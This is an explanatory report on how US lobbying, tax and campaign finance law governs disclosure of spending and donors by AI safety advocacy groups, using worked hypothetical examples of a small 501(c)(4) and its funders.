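# Lobbying registration and donor disclosure rules for AI safety groups

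## The groups, their money and the laws that apply

Several US advocacy groups lobby Congress and state legislatures for laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The laws they favor require AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or submit to outside audits, and California, New York and Illinois have already passed some. The groups are funded mostly by donations from individuals and foundations. Three bodies of law determine how much the public can learn about their lobbying and funding. Lobbying law covers attempts to influence legislation and regulation, tax law covers the groups as nonprofits, and campaign finance law covers money in elections. Public records usually show roughly what a group spent on lobbying and which bills it worked on, but finding out who gave the money is much harder and often impossible.

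### The groups

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government rather than the companies. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they also asked for mandatory independent evaluations of AI models and urged Congress to let states go further. Many signers, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, are consumer or good-government organizations with broad agendas. Five others work mainly on AI, and all five appear in federal or state lobbying records.

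The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy sister of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The fund registered as a federal lobbying organization in September 2023. It says on its website that it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely. Its priorities include securing computing hardware and preventing malicious uses of AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is also a 501(c)(4). ARI says Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. It covers current harms from AI as well as longer-term risks.

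Encode AI has perhaps the longest legislative record of the five. It was the formal sponsor of California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. Encode also claims some credit for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its home page does not give its legal form, but Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying filings, describes it as a 501(c)(4).

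The Secure AI Project often works alongside Encode in state capitals. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, a nonprofit database entry, lists the group as a 501(c)(4) in San Francisco.

The fifth group signed the Senate letter as the Alliance for Secure AI, but The Alliance for Secure AI Action made the federal lobbying filings. The filings do not show what kind of nonprofit the latter is, because the federal form has no field for tax status.

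### Two legal forms

A 501(c)(3) is a charity, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may spend only a limited part of its resources on lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. It files a yearly return, Form 990, which is mostly public, but the public copy leaves out donors' names unless the charity is a private foundation.

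A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organization. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Like a 501(c)(3), it files Form 990 but does not have to publish its donors' names. Special rules apply to Schedule B, the part of the form that lists large contributors, so the public copy omits the names.

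Many advocates run both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3), and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). American Security Foundation's *Organization Overviews* describes how another pair divides its work. The foundation, a charity, pays for research, scholarship and public awareness, while the American Security Fund, a 501(c)(4), works with elected officials, industry leaders and security experts. The public can see a charity's grants to its sister organization on the charity's Form 990, but the charity's own donors remain unnamed.

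### What a group spends and where its money comes from

US law treats an advocacy group's spending on lobbying very differently from the identity of its donors. Complaints that a group is "not transparent" tend to conflate the two.

A federal lobbying report is almost entirely about spending. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is a typical example. Filers give a good-faith estimate of their lobbying income or expenses to the nearest $10,000. The Alliance reported lobbying both chambers of Congress on seven pieces of legislation, including the annual defense authorization bill, the GUARD Act and the Chip Security Act. It named three lobbyists and listed earlier jobs for one of them, Riki Parikh, with two senators and at the Department of Homeland Security. The form has no line for donors, so the report doesn't show who paid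 for the lobbying.

State records leave a similar gap, showing what groups spend but not who funds them. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (April 2026) used these records to track Encode and the Secure AI Project in three Republican-controlled states. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same firm within days of each other in early January and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. The article also reported a $10,000 check from Encode to the campaign of a Utah legislator who introduced a bill that both groups supported. It noted that the Secure AI Project does not publicly disclose its donors.

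Unlike the Secure AI Project, Encode and ARI name some of their funders. The groups make this choice themselves, since tax law neither requires a 501(c)(4) to publish a list of funders nor prevents it from publishing a partial one. Encode's *Donate* page names seven foundations and other institutions, and says that rank-and-file employees of all the frontier AI companies have also given, without naming any of them. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. ARI has a policy against taking money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Outsiders can't check either policy against the groups' public filings.

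### The three bodies of law

The table gives the federal rules in outline.

| Body of law | Who files | Where | How often | Does the filing name donors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Lobbying firms, and organizations with lobbyists on staff | Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate | On registering, then quarterly; political contributions twice a year | Rarely: mainly organizations that both help pay for the lobbying and help direct it, and some foreign entities |
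| Tax | Most tax-exempt organizations | Internal Revenue Service | Yearly | Not in the public copy, except for private foundations |
| Campaign finance | Political committees, including PACs and super PACs | Federal Election Commission | Monthly or quarterly in election years, with extra reports near elections | Yes, if they give more than $200 in a year |

The main federal lobbying statute is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007. *Compliance Webinar* (Gross, 2026), a set of slides for corporate and trade association staff, lists the Act's three forms. The LD-1 is the registration, due 45 days after lobbying begins, although a group that lobbies only a little may fall below the thresholds and never have to file one. The LD-2 is the quarterly activity report of the kind the Alliance filed. The LD-203, filed twice a year, covers political contributions made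 by the group and its lobbyists and does not list the group's donors. States have their own lobbying laws, and California's Political Reform Act matters most here because so much AI legislation has started in Sacramento.

The tax return is the slowest of the three records. A group files it after its financial year has closed, often with an extension, so a gift made in January may not show up even in the totals until well into the following year. Returns are easy to look up in ProPublica's free database of nonprofits. An entry there, such as *Secure Families Initiative Inc* (an unrelated 501(c)(4)), gives the organization's type, whether gifts to it are deductible, and its filings by year.

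Only campaign finance law routinely makes donors' names public. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Both report to the Federal Election Commission. Some safety groups that lobby also have a PAC, which files reports separately from its parent. For example, ARI PAC (2026) filed a report on June 10, 2026, covering the three weeks to June 3, ahead of New York's June 23 primary.

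Donors can still remain anonymous when they give through a 501(c)(4), because a super PAC must name the 501(c)(4) that gave to it, but the 501(c)(4) need not name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that advocates AI safeguards, had moved at least $5.5 million into super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it went to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from someone else, and the public record did not show whom. Six individuals had also given directly to the PACs in the same network, and their names were public. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action put its total fundraising at $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it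 has raised $80 million* (2026).

The industry side uses the same kinds of groups, but money moves between them in the other direction. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discloses all its donors, as Transformer acknowledged. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that argues for industry-friendly federal rules. Transformer judged that Build American AI almost certainly has other donors it does not disclose. Build American AI was not the main vehicle for election spending, however, whereas Public First Action was passing money on to super PACs.

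People often call such groups "dark money" groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the term for groups that spend on elections without disclosing the sources of the money. That definition excludes a 501(c)(4) that only lobbies, though its donors are just as hard to identify.

Totals for "AI safety money" or "AI industry money" can mix traceable and untraceable sums. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. One of those groups, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), and only the super PAC has to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's total for the industry is more than $180 million, but it counts gifts rather than spending. It also includes gifts from Anthropic, which shows that a company can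 be counted as industry in one total and be the best-known funder of a safety group in another.

### Following a $100,000 gift

A hypothetical case shows what the public records cover. A retired engineer gives $100,000 to Lakeside AI Safety Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants Congress to require audits of AI models. Lakeside has no lobbyist on its staff, and over three calendar quarters it pays a Washington lobbying firm $60,000. It spends the other $40,000 on text messages asking voters to call their senators about the audit bill.

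The gift creates no public record that names the engineer. Lakeside's next public Form 990 will include the $100,000 in its total contributions but will not show how many people gave that money.

The payment to the firm is the most visible step. The firm registers with Lakeside as its client and files three quarterly reports, each showing $20,000 in income. ARI appears in federal records the same way, as the client on a registration by Neil Hill Global Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm.

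When the firm's lobbyists meet Senate staff, the quarterly report lists the lobbyists' names, the bill and "U.S. Senate", but not the offices they visited, the dates, or what they asked for.

The text messages leave almost no public record. Urging the public to contact officials is grassroots lobbying, which the firm's federal reports do not cover, so the $40,000 appears only as part of the yearly expenses on Lakeside's tax return. The Washington Examiner reported that a real group, Encode, used this tactic in Utah, where it commissioned a poll on a state AI safety bill and cited the results in mass text messages asking voters to press their representatives.

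Someone who starts from the bill can therefore trace the lobbying to the lobbyists, their firm and then Lakeside. If the donor is a private individual, like the engineer, they can't trace the money any further. A foundation would have to list the same grant on its own tax return, and some funders also publish their grants voluntarily. Open Philanthropy, for example, posted a $3 million, two-year grant to ARI on its website. If the engineer had given the $100,000 to a super PAC instead, a federal report would show the name and the amount, usually within a few months.

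An AI company that spent $100,000 on its own lobbyists would file the same forms as Lakeside's firm, but the forms would name the company as the client, so readers would see at once who was paying. If the company instead gave the $100,000 to a sympathetic 501(c)(4) and took no part in directing the lobbying, its name would be as hard to find as the engineer's.

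## When a group must register as a federal lobbyist, and what goes unreported

In the Lakeside example, the group hired a lobbying firm, which handled the registration. A group that sends its own staff to Capitol Hill must register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) only if a paid staff member makes more than one lobbying contact, the same person spends at least 20 percent of their time on lobbying, and the group spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A small group can talk to Congress every week and never have to file a form if it doesn't meet all three conditions.

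Congress aimed the Lobbying Disclosure Act at lobbyists rather than funders. In the findings that open the Act's chapter of the U.S. Code, Congress stressed public awareness of "the efforts of paid lobbyists" and did not mention people who give money to advocacy groups. Most of the practical detail comes from the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. The guidance does not have the force of law, but it explains how these two offices, which receive the filings, read the statute.

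### Contacts and covered officials

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. It must concern federal legislation, a federal rule or policy, the running of a federal program (including contracts and grants), or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Asking a senator's aide to support an AI audit bill is a lobbying contact, but asking a state legislator to support a similar state bill is not.

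In Congress, the covered officials are members and the staff of members, committees and the leadership. The executive branch list is much narrower. It covers the President, the Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, appointees in the top five pay levels (the "Executive Schedule"), generals and admirals, and "Schedule C" employees, who are political appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Senior career managers do not count unless they fall into one of these groups.

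According to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, a lobbyist who phones one official in the morning and another in the afternoon about the same bill has made two contacts. A call that breaks off and resumes later may count as one, but discussions with the same official on different days normally count separately. The second contact can come in a later quarter than the first.

### The 20 percent test

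The time test counts "lobbying activities", which include contacts with officials and the work that supports them, such as planning, research and coordination with other groups' lobbying. Background research counts only if the person doing it intends, at the time, that it be used in contacts. A researcher who writes a public report on testing AI models is not lobbying, even if a colleague later takes the report to a Senate office.

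The same person has to make the contacts and put in the time. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One speaks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but never speaks to officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

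The percentage is a share of the time a person works for a particular client, not of their whole working week. Some advocates split their time between a charity and its sister 501(c)(4), which count as separate clients. Someone who works half the week for each, and lobbies only for the 501(c)(4), reaches 20 percent there by spending 10 percent of the week on lobbying. The test applies to any three-month period, not just calendar quarters, so lobbying concentrated between February and April can make someone a lobbyist even if they wouldn't meet the test in either calendar quarter.

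### The money threshold and the deadline

An organization with its own lobbyist is exempt from registering if its lobbying expenses do not exceed $16,000 in the quarter and it does not expect them to. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter for lobbying. Congress originally set these quarterly figures at $10,000 and $2,500 and tied them to inflation. According to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026), the current amounts took effect on January 1, 2025, and the next adjustment is on January 1, 2029.

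Spending that counts toward the $16,000 includes the cost of staff who support the lobbying but aren't lobbyists, as well as payments to outside firms. In one example from the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, a trade association spends $8,500 on an employee's lobbying and another $8,500 on a colleague's supporting work. The association must register because the total is $17,000. It would also have to register if the two employees' work cost $10,000 and it paid an outside firm $7,000.

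Sister organizations that are separate legal entities each apply the tests to their own staff and expenses, rather than combining their spending.

A group that meets all the tests has 45 days to register. The period starts when the group hires someone to make lobbying contacts or when an employee makes a second contact, whichever comes first. In an example from the guidance, an employee who spends 25 percent of her time on a legislative issue contacts her company's local congressman on June 1, with no plans to contact him again. The company does not have to register. Her boss later tells her to follow up, and she contacts the congressman again on August 5. She is now a lobbyist, and the company has 45 days from that date to register.

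### A five-person group

Northgate AI Policy is a hypothetical 501(c)(4) with five full-time staff and no outside lobbyists. It wants Congress to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table covers one calendar quarter. Each person's total cost includes salary, benefits and a share of overhead. The lobbying cost is that total multiplied by the fraction of time the person spent on lobbying activities.

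| Staff member | Lobbying contacts | Share of time on lobbying activities | Total cost | Lobbying cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director | 4 | 10% | $45,000 | $4,500 |
| Policy director | 9 | 18% | $35,000 | $6,300 |
| Researcher | 0 | 30% | $28,000 | $8,400 |
| Operations manager | 0 | 5% | $22,000 | $1,100 |
| Communications manager | 0 | 0% | $25,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | 13 | | $155,000 | $20,300 |

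The researcher writes briefing papers for the two directors' meetings, and the operations manager arranges the meetings and travel. The communications manager writes op-eds and runs a text-message campaign aimed at voters, which does not count as lobbying under the LDA.

Northgate spends well over $16,000 and makes 13 lobbying contacts, but it does not have to register because none of its staff counts as a lobbyist. The two directors talk to Congress but spend too little time on lobbying, and the researcher, who spends enough time on it, never talks to Congress.

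Northgate would have to register if its policy director spent 20 percent of the quarter on lobbying instead of 18, a difference of about ten hours for someone working 40-hour weeks. The policy director would then become a lobbyist, and Northgate's lobbying costs would rise to $21,000. Northgate would also have to register if the policy director stayed at 18 percent but the researcher joined two of the meetings and argued for the bill.

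A change in spending can again change whether Northgate must register. Suppose the policy director stays at 20 percent, but the researcher writes a public report instead of briefing papers. The researcher's $8,400 no longer counts, so the total falls to $12,600 and Northgate is exempt. If Northgate then pays a lobbying firm $5,000 for help, the total rises to $17,600 and it must register. The firm would probably have to register too, with Northgate as its client, because $5,000 is above the $3,500 threshold for firms.

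If Northgate registers with costs of $21,000, its quarterly report will show $20,000 after rounding and name only the policy director. It must file every quarter until it formally ends the registration, even if its lobbying falls back below the thresholds.

These calculations matter mostly to small groups. One full-time lobbyist who costs more than $64,000 a year puts any employer over the money threshold, so an AI company with a Washington office will rarely be unsure whether it must register.

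The LDA bars any 501(c)(4) that engages in lobbying activities from receiving federal grants or loans, so Northgate could lose access to them even if it never has to register.

### What the forms contain

| Form | When it is due | What the filer must report |
|---|---|---|
| LD-1 (registration) | Within 45 days | The registrant and client; the issues; each lobbyist, with any covered government job in the previous 20 years and any conviction for offenses such as bribery or fraud; certain affiliated organizations and foreign entities |
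| LD-2 (quarterly report) | 20 days after the quarter ends | The issues and bill numbers; the houses of Congress and agencies contacted; the lobbyists who worked on each issue area; income or expenses to the nearest $10,000, or a box for "less than $5,000" |
| LD-203 (contributions report) | January 30 and July 30 | Contributions totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate, officeholder, leadership PAC or party committee; payments for events honoring officials; gifts of $200 or more to presidential library foundations and inaugural committees; a statement that the filer has not knowingly broken congressional gift rules |

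The registrant and each of its lobbyists file separate LD-203s, even if they have no contributions to report.

An LD-2 gives a fair idea of what the lobbying was about. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate expect a description that the public can understand without looking the bill up, so a bill number alone is not enough. If the client cares about only one part of a long bill, the report should identify that part.

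A lobbying report leaves out what the lobbyists asked for and which offices they visited. A safety group that wants tighter controls on chip exports and a chip maker that opposes them can list the same bill in the same words in their reports. A reader has to look at their public statements to find out which side each is on.

Anyone making an oral lobbying contact must say whether they are registered and name their client if the official asks, so the official can learn slightly more than the public can.

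A registration must name some organizations that fund and help direct the lobbying, but the LDA's registration provision in the U.S. Code (2018) does not extend this duty to information about individuals who are members of the client or donate to it. Northgate could get its whole budget from one person and file a complete, accurate registration without naming that person.

The LD-203 covers only some political contributions. Filers need not report gifts to state candidates, such as Encode's $10,000 check to a Utah legislator's campaign. They also need not report gifts to super PACs, although the super PACs' own reports would show them.

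The reports can also come too late to inform a debate, because Congress may vote on a bill before they are due. A firm that takes on a client on January 1 has until February 14 to register and until April 20 to file its first quarterly report. If a registered organization adds a lobbyist in early January, the public may not see the lobbyist's name until April 20.

### Work that stays out of the reports

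Congress wrote 19 exceptions into the definition of a lobbying contact, and several cover the everyday work of policy groups. An excepted communication doesn't count as a contact, but the time spent on it may still count toward the 20 percent threshold. According to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, an excepted communication is a lobbying activity if it supports another communication that is a lobbying contact. For example, a call to ask about a bill's status is not normally a contact, but the time counts if the caller is preparing to lobby on the bill.

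Testimony before a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact, and neither is a written statement for the hearing record. Comments that answer a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposed rules, are also exempt if they go to the official named in the notice. A safety group could therefore testify on an AI bill and comment on three proposed rules without making a lobbying contact. These exceptions keep little from the public, because testimony and comments usually go on the public record under the group's name. They are often more informative than an LD-2 because they set out the group's arguments.

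When an official asks a group for specific information and the group replies in writing, the reply is not a lobbying contact, and nobody has to publish it. This exception is useful to groups with technical expertise. A Senate aide drafting a bill might ask how to define the most powerful AI models, and the answer could end up in the text. AI companies can use the exception as easily as safety groups can, and they often know more about their own models than anyone else does. The exception does not cover an answer given by phone or a memo that nobody asked for. If the group is also lobbying that office on the bill, the hours spent on the reply can count toward the 20 percent threshold.

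Grassroots campaigns and advertising can involve much larger sums. Material distributed to the public is not a lobbying contact, and the guidance treats grassroots lobbying as outside the LDA's definition of lobbying activities. In its example, a company that wants a bypass built around a city pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees. By the same reasoning, Lakeside's $40,000 of text messages would have stayed out of its LD-2s even if it had been a registrant. An AI company would also not have to report the airtime for a $10 million television campaign against a safety bill. These exclusions don't apply to a registrant that chooses to report its expenses under tax-law definitions, which include grassroots lobbying.

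At federal agencies, the main reporting gap is meetings with career staff, who do much of the government's technical work. A group can meet them as often as it likes without making a lobbying contact. The meetings might still count as supporting activity if the group uses them to prepare for a conversation with a covered official.

Even among political appointees, it can be hard to tell who is covered. The law firm Wiley explains in *OPMs New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting* that cabinet secretaries clearly are, but it is not always clear who is in the lower four levels of the Executive Schedule or who currently holds a Schedule C job. A lobbyist can ask, and the official or their office must answer.

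A 2026 rule on career employees in policy-making jobs, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, may add to the confusion about which officials the LDA covers. The LDA defines some covered officials in language similar to the rule's. Under the lobbying guidance, which predates the rule, that language refers only to Schedule C employees.

Unpaid advocates fall outside the LDA too. A lobbyist has to receive money or some other compensation, and the Act's definition of an employee excludes volunteers. A retired engineer who spends months visiting Senate offices for Northgate without pay does not become its lobbyist, and neither does a wealthy donor who phones senators on their own account. A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client it serves for free, because it earns no income to count toward the $3,500 threshold. A registered group's spending on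 volunteers does appear in its reports, at least as part of a total. The guidance lists "fly-ins", in which supporters travel to Washington to meet officials, among lobbying expenses.

Paid staff who spend less than 20 percent of their time lobbying do not count as lobbyists. For someone on a 40-hour week, that allows about 100 hours of lobbying a quarter. If their employer is registered because of someone else's work, it includes the cost of those hours in its reported total but does not name those staff.

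The same rule keeps many chief executives off the lists of lobbyists. In another example from the guidance, the head of a defense contractor flies to Washington to meet a Defense Department official about a contract. The company reports the airfare and a share of the executive's pay but does not list the executive as a lobbyist. The head of an AI company, or a prominent scientist who runs a safety group, could meet a dozen senators in a week and not be named in any federal lobbying report.

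### Enforcement

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate review filings for accuracy, completeness and timeliness. They cannot fine anyone or, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021) explains, make binding rules. When they find a problem, they write to the filer, who has 60 days to respond. If the filer does not respond adequately, they refer the matter to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which can bring a civil or criminal case.

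Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2024), anyone who knowingly breaks the LDA, or knowingly fails to correct a defective filing within 60 days of a notice, faces a civil fine of up to $200,000. The government must prove a civil violation only on the balance of probabilities. Someone who breaks the law knowingly and corruptly can go to prison for up to five years.

In practice, enforcement consists mostly of reminders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviews compliance with the LDA every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) reports that the US Attorney's Office received 12,391 referrals for missing LD-2s and LD-203s from filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, filers had submitted the missing reports in about 46 percent of those cases. Many of the unresolved cases involved individual lobbyists who had left the firm in question.

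The office has one full-time coordinator for this work, three part-time paralegals, and attorneys it can call on. A full-time investigator retired in 2025, and the office planned to fill the post in 2026. Officials told GAO that they had adequate resources. They reported no civil or criminal enforcement actions against lobbyists for LDA violations in 2025.

GAO's auditors also tested a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 LD-2s filed for the year from July 2024 to June 2025. The sample excluded reports that showed no lobbying activity or less than $5,000 in income or expenses. The auditors interviewed the filers or their representatives and asked for documents supporting what they had reported. They also compared 160 LD-203s with the Federal Election Commission's records of political contributions.

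GAO estimated that filers had documents confirming their income or expenses for 94 percent of LD-2 reports, and documents confirming every listed lobbyist for 80 percent. Reports without such documents may still be accurate, because lobbyists have no legal duty to keep them.

Disclosure was worse for lobbyists' earlier government jobs. About 22 percent of LD-2s may not have properly disclosed such a job, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. This matters because a lobbyist's former employer in Congress is often the best clue to whom they know there.

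An estimated 7 percent of LD-203 reports left out at least one contribution, with a margin of error of up to 5 percentage points. GAO found 14 such reports in its sample. The filers amended all of them after GAO's review, although one amendment was incomplete.

These findings are good evidence about organizations that register, but GAO has no duty to look for those that should have registered and did not, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. The referrals to the US Attorney do not cover these failures either, because they concern missing quarterly and contribution reports. If Northgate put its policy director's time at 18 percent when the true figure was 20, the audit and the referral figures would probably not reveal the mistake. Timesheets might show the true figure, but the LDA has no special record-keeping rules, so Northgate would not have to keep them.

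## When a federal lobbying report must name a funder

Only one rule in the LDA requires a lobbying filing to name a US funder. A registration must name any organization, other than the client, that both gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. The LD-1 has a section for these "affiliated organizations". A foundation does not have to be named if it pays for all of a safety group's lobbying but leaves the decisions to the group, or if it helps set the strategy but pays nothing. A separate, stricter rule covers foreign funders.

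### What counts toward the $5,000

A funder's money can go to the lobbying firm or to the group that hired it. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), the money counts only if it is contributed "to fund the lobbying activities of the registrant". A grant restricted to a public report about AI testing would not count. A grant for the group's general budget is harder to classify, because part of it may pay lobbyists.

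The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate say a contribution may take any form and may be indirect. In one of their examples, a company sets up a subsidiary with $1 million, and the subsidiary uses some of it for a lobbyist's salary and office. They conclude that the parent has "probably" contributed $5,000 toward the lobbying. The same reasoning could cover an unrestricted grant to a safety group, although the example involves a parent company rather than a grantmaker. It could also cover a charity that pays some of its sister 501(c)(4)'s lobbying costs. If the charity's staff also help choose which bills to work on, the 501(c)(4)'s registration should name the charity.

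Only the share of an association member's dues that pays for lobbying counts toward the disclosure threshold. The guidance gives the example of a member that pays $1,000 a month and has an employee on the group that plans the association's lobbying. The member participates actively, but the registration does not have to name it because $3,000 a quarter is below the threshold.

An organization meets the threshold only if it gives more than $5,000 in a single quarter. Read literally, the rule covers an organization that gives $20,000 in January but not one that gives $5,000 every quarter. Unlike the registration thresholds, the $5,000 threshold does not rise with inflation.

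### Active and passive funders

The Clerk and the Secretary give examples of both kinds of role:

| Active participation | Passive role |
|---|---|
| Helping to choose or keep lobbyists | Giving money or paying dues |
| Setting priorities among legislative issues | Receiving reports on legislation |
| Designing lobbying strategy | Occasionally answering requests for technical expertise |
| Taking a leading role in forming a coalition | Attending a general meeting |
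| Sitting on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions | Giving a view on goals on the same terms as every other member, for example in a questionnaire |

A funder that occasionally comments informally on strategy isn't active if it has no authority to direct the lobbying and its role is otherwise minor. For example, a foundation remains passive if its program officer once suggests a bill over lunch, but it is active if the officer approves the group's list of priority bills every quarter.

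A board seat sometimes makes a member an active participant. In one example, an association has 20 member organizations, and lobbying is a substantial part of its mission. A member whose employee represents it on the board is an active participant. In another, the association has 1,000 members, and lobbying is a modest part of its work. Its board approves only the overall lobbying budget and leaves the rest to a committee, so a board seat is not active participation. A 501(c)(4) that exists mainly to pass AI safety laws looks more like the first association, so a foundation with a representative on its board will probably be named on the form if it also pays enough.

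### The 2007 change

Congress wrote the present test in the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, and it took effect in January 2008. The act kept the threshold at the same rate, previously expressed as $10,000 in six months, but changed the test of involvement. Before 2008, a registration had to name a contributing organization only if that organization planned, supervised or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part".

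The Clerk and the Secretary read "in major part" as about 20 percent of the control or supervision. Under the earlier test, ten companies with an equal say in a coalition's lobbying would each have had 10 percent, so none would have had to be named on the form. The present test covers any of them that pays enough, because each takes an active part. A federal appeals court has upheld this rule.

### Donors who are individuals

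The rule covers only funders that are organizations, and the LDA defines an organization as "a person or entity other than an individual". Northgate can therefore leave an individual donor out of its report, even if that person is its only donor, picks its lobbyists and approves every bill it supports.

In 2007, Congress added a sentence to the LDA that exempts individual members and donors from disclosure, including those who give to the affiliated organization rather than the client. If another 501(c)(4) helps pay for and direct Northgate's lobbying, Northgate must name that group but not the people who financed it.

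The LD-1 form is worded more loosely than the statute. On the form that a lobbying firm filed for ARI, Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), the question covers any "entity" that contributes and "participates". It omits the word "actively" and any reminder that individuals don't count. A cautious filer relying only on the form might name a funder that the law doesn't require it to name.

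Whether a report must name a donor can depend on how the donor pays. If the donor hires a lobbying firm directly, the registration must name the donor as the firm's client, because a client can be an individual. If the donor gives through a family foundation or a company, the rule can apply to that organization, but only if it takes an active part, either itself or through an employee acting in that role. If a donor joins Northgate's strategy calls, the filer would have to decide whether the donor is there for the foundation or as a private person.

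### Funders listed on a website

A registrant can leave an affiliated organization off the form if the client's public website lists it as a member or contributor. The registration must then give the address of the specific web page. If the page later stops listing the organization, the registrant has to update its filing.

This exception does not apply to an organization that plans, supervises or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part". These are the words of the pre-2008 test, so the 20 percent figure presumably applies here too. The result for a US organization that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying is:

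| The organization's part in the lobbying | What the registration must show |
|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing |
| Active, with less than about 20 percent of the control | Its name, or the address of a web page that lists it |
| Active, with about 20 percent or more | Its name |

A reader learns less from a web address than from a name on the form. The page may list 200 contributors without showing which of them help run the lobbying, and it does not have to show how much anyone gave. The page can also change. The Clerk and the Secretary must keep registrations for at least six years after they end, but they do not have to keep old versions of a client's web page.

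### Foreign funders

A registration must name any foreign entity that "plans, supervises, controls, directs, finances, or subsidizes" the client's activities, in whole or in major part. Any one of these is enough, so a foreign funder may have to be named even if it has no say in the lobbying. The money does not have to be for lobbying either, because the provision covers the client's activities in general. A Swiss foundation that provides half of a safety group's budget must be named, but a Boston foundation that makes the same grant and leaves the lobbying to the group does not have to be.

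The rule also covers foreign entities that own at least 20 percent of the client, and foreign affiliates of the client with a direct interest in the outcome of the lobbying. All of these tests also apply to the client's affiliated organizations, so the foreign owner of an affiliated organization can appear in the report.

The guidance's 20 percent figure for "major part" applies to control or supervision, and the Clerk and the Secretary give no figure for financing. The obvious equivalent is 20 percent of the client's budget, but a filer could argue for another number.

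Neither the website exception nor the protection for individual donors applies to foreign entities. The form must give a US affiliated organization's name, address and principal place of business. For a foreign entity, it must also give any ownership share and the amount of any contribution over $5,000 to the lobbying. The quarterly reports describe the foreign entity's interest in the issues.

This rule can apply to individuals. The LDA takes its definition of a foreign entity from the *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a 1938 law on agents of foreign interests. That definition covers a "person outside of the United States", which can be an individual, but excludes US citizens who are domiciled (have their permanent home) in the United States.

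Individual foreign donors are covered, but whether a donor counts as foreign depends on where they live as well as on their nationality. A French engineer who lives in San Francisco counts as a domestic donor, while an American who has settled permanently in London can count as a foreign entity.

### How coalitions register

When a coalition hires lobbyists, the client is the coalition, not its members, even if the coalition is not a legal entity and has no formal name. In that case, the registrant has to make up a name for it and add a description such as "(Informal Coalition)". Without the affiliated-organization rule, a group of companies could lobby under an invented name and none of them would have to appear in the filing.

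A similar problem arises when one lobbying firm hires another. In the guidance's example, a client's regular firm hires and pays a specialist firm. The specialist's registration must show that the regular firm is acting on behalf of the client, and must list the client as an affiliate.

### Five cases

Suppose Northgate has registered. It spends $155,000 a quarter, including $21,000 (about 14 percent) on lobbying. Four of these five invented funders support Northgate, and the fifth belongs to an industry coalition.

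| Funder | What the funder does | Is it named? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation making a general grant | Gives $100,000 in one quarter and reads Northgate's reports | No | About $14,000 of the grant may pay for lobbying, but the foundation is passive |
| Foundation with a committee seat | Makes the same grant, and its policy officer represents it on Northgate's eight-member lobbying committee | Yes, or the form gives a web address | The foundation helps pay for the lobbying and takes an active part |
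| Individual donor in the US | Gives $400,000, chooses the bills and picks the lobbyists | No | An individual is not an organization |
| AI company in a ten-member coalition | Pays $50,000 toward the lobbying in one quarter, and its vice president is one of ten people directing the strategy | Yes, or the form gives a web address | The company helps pay for the lobbying and takes an active part |
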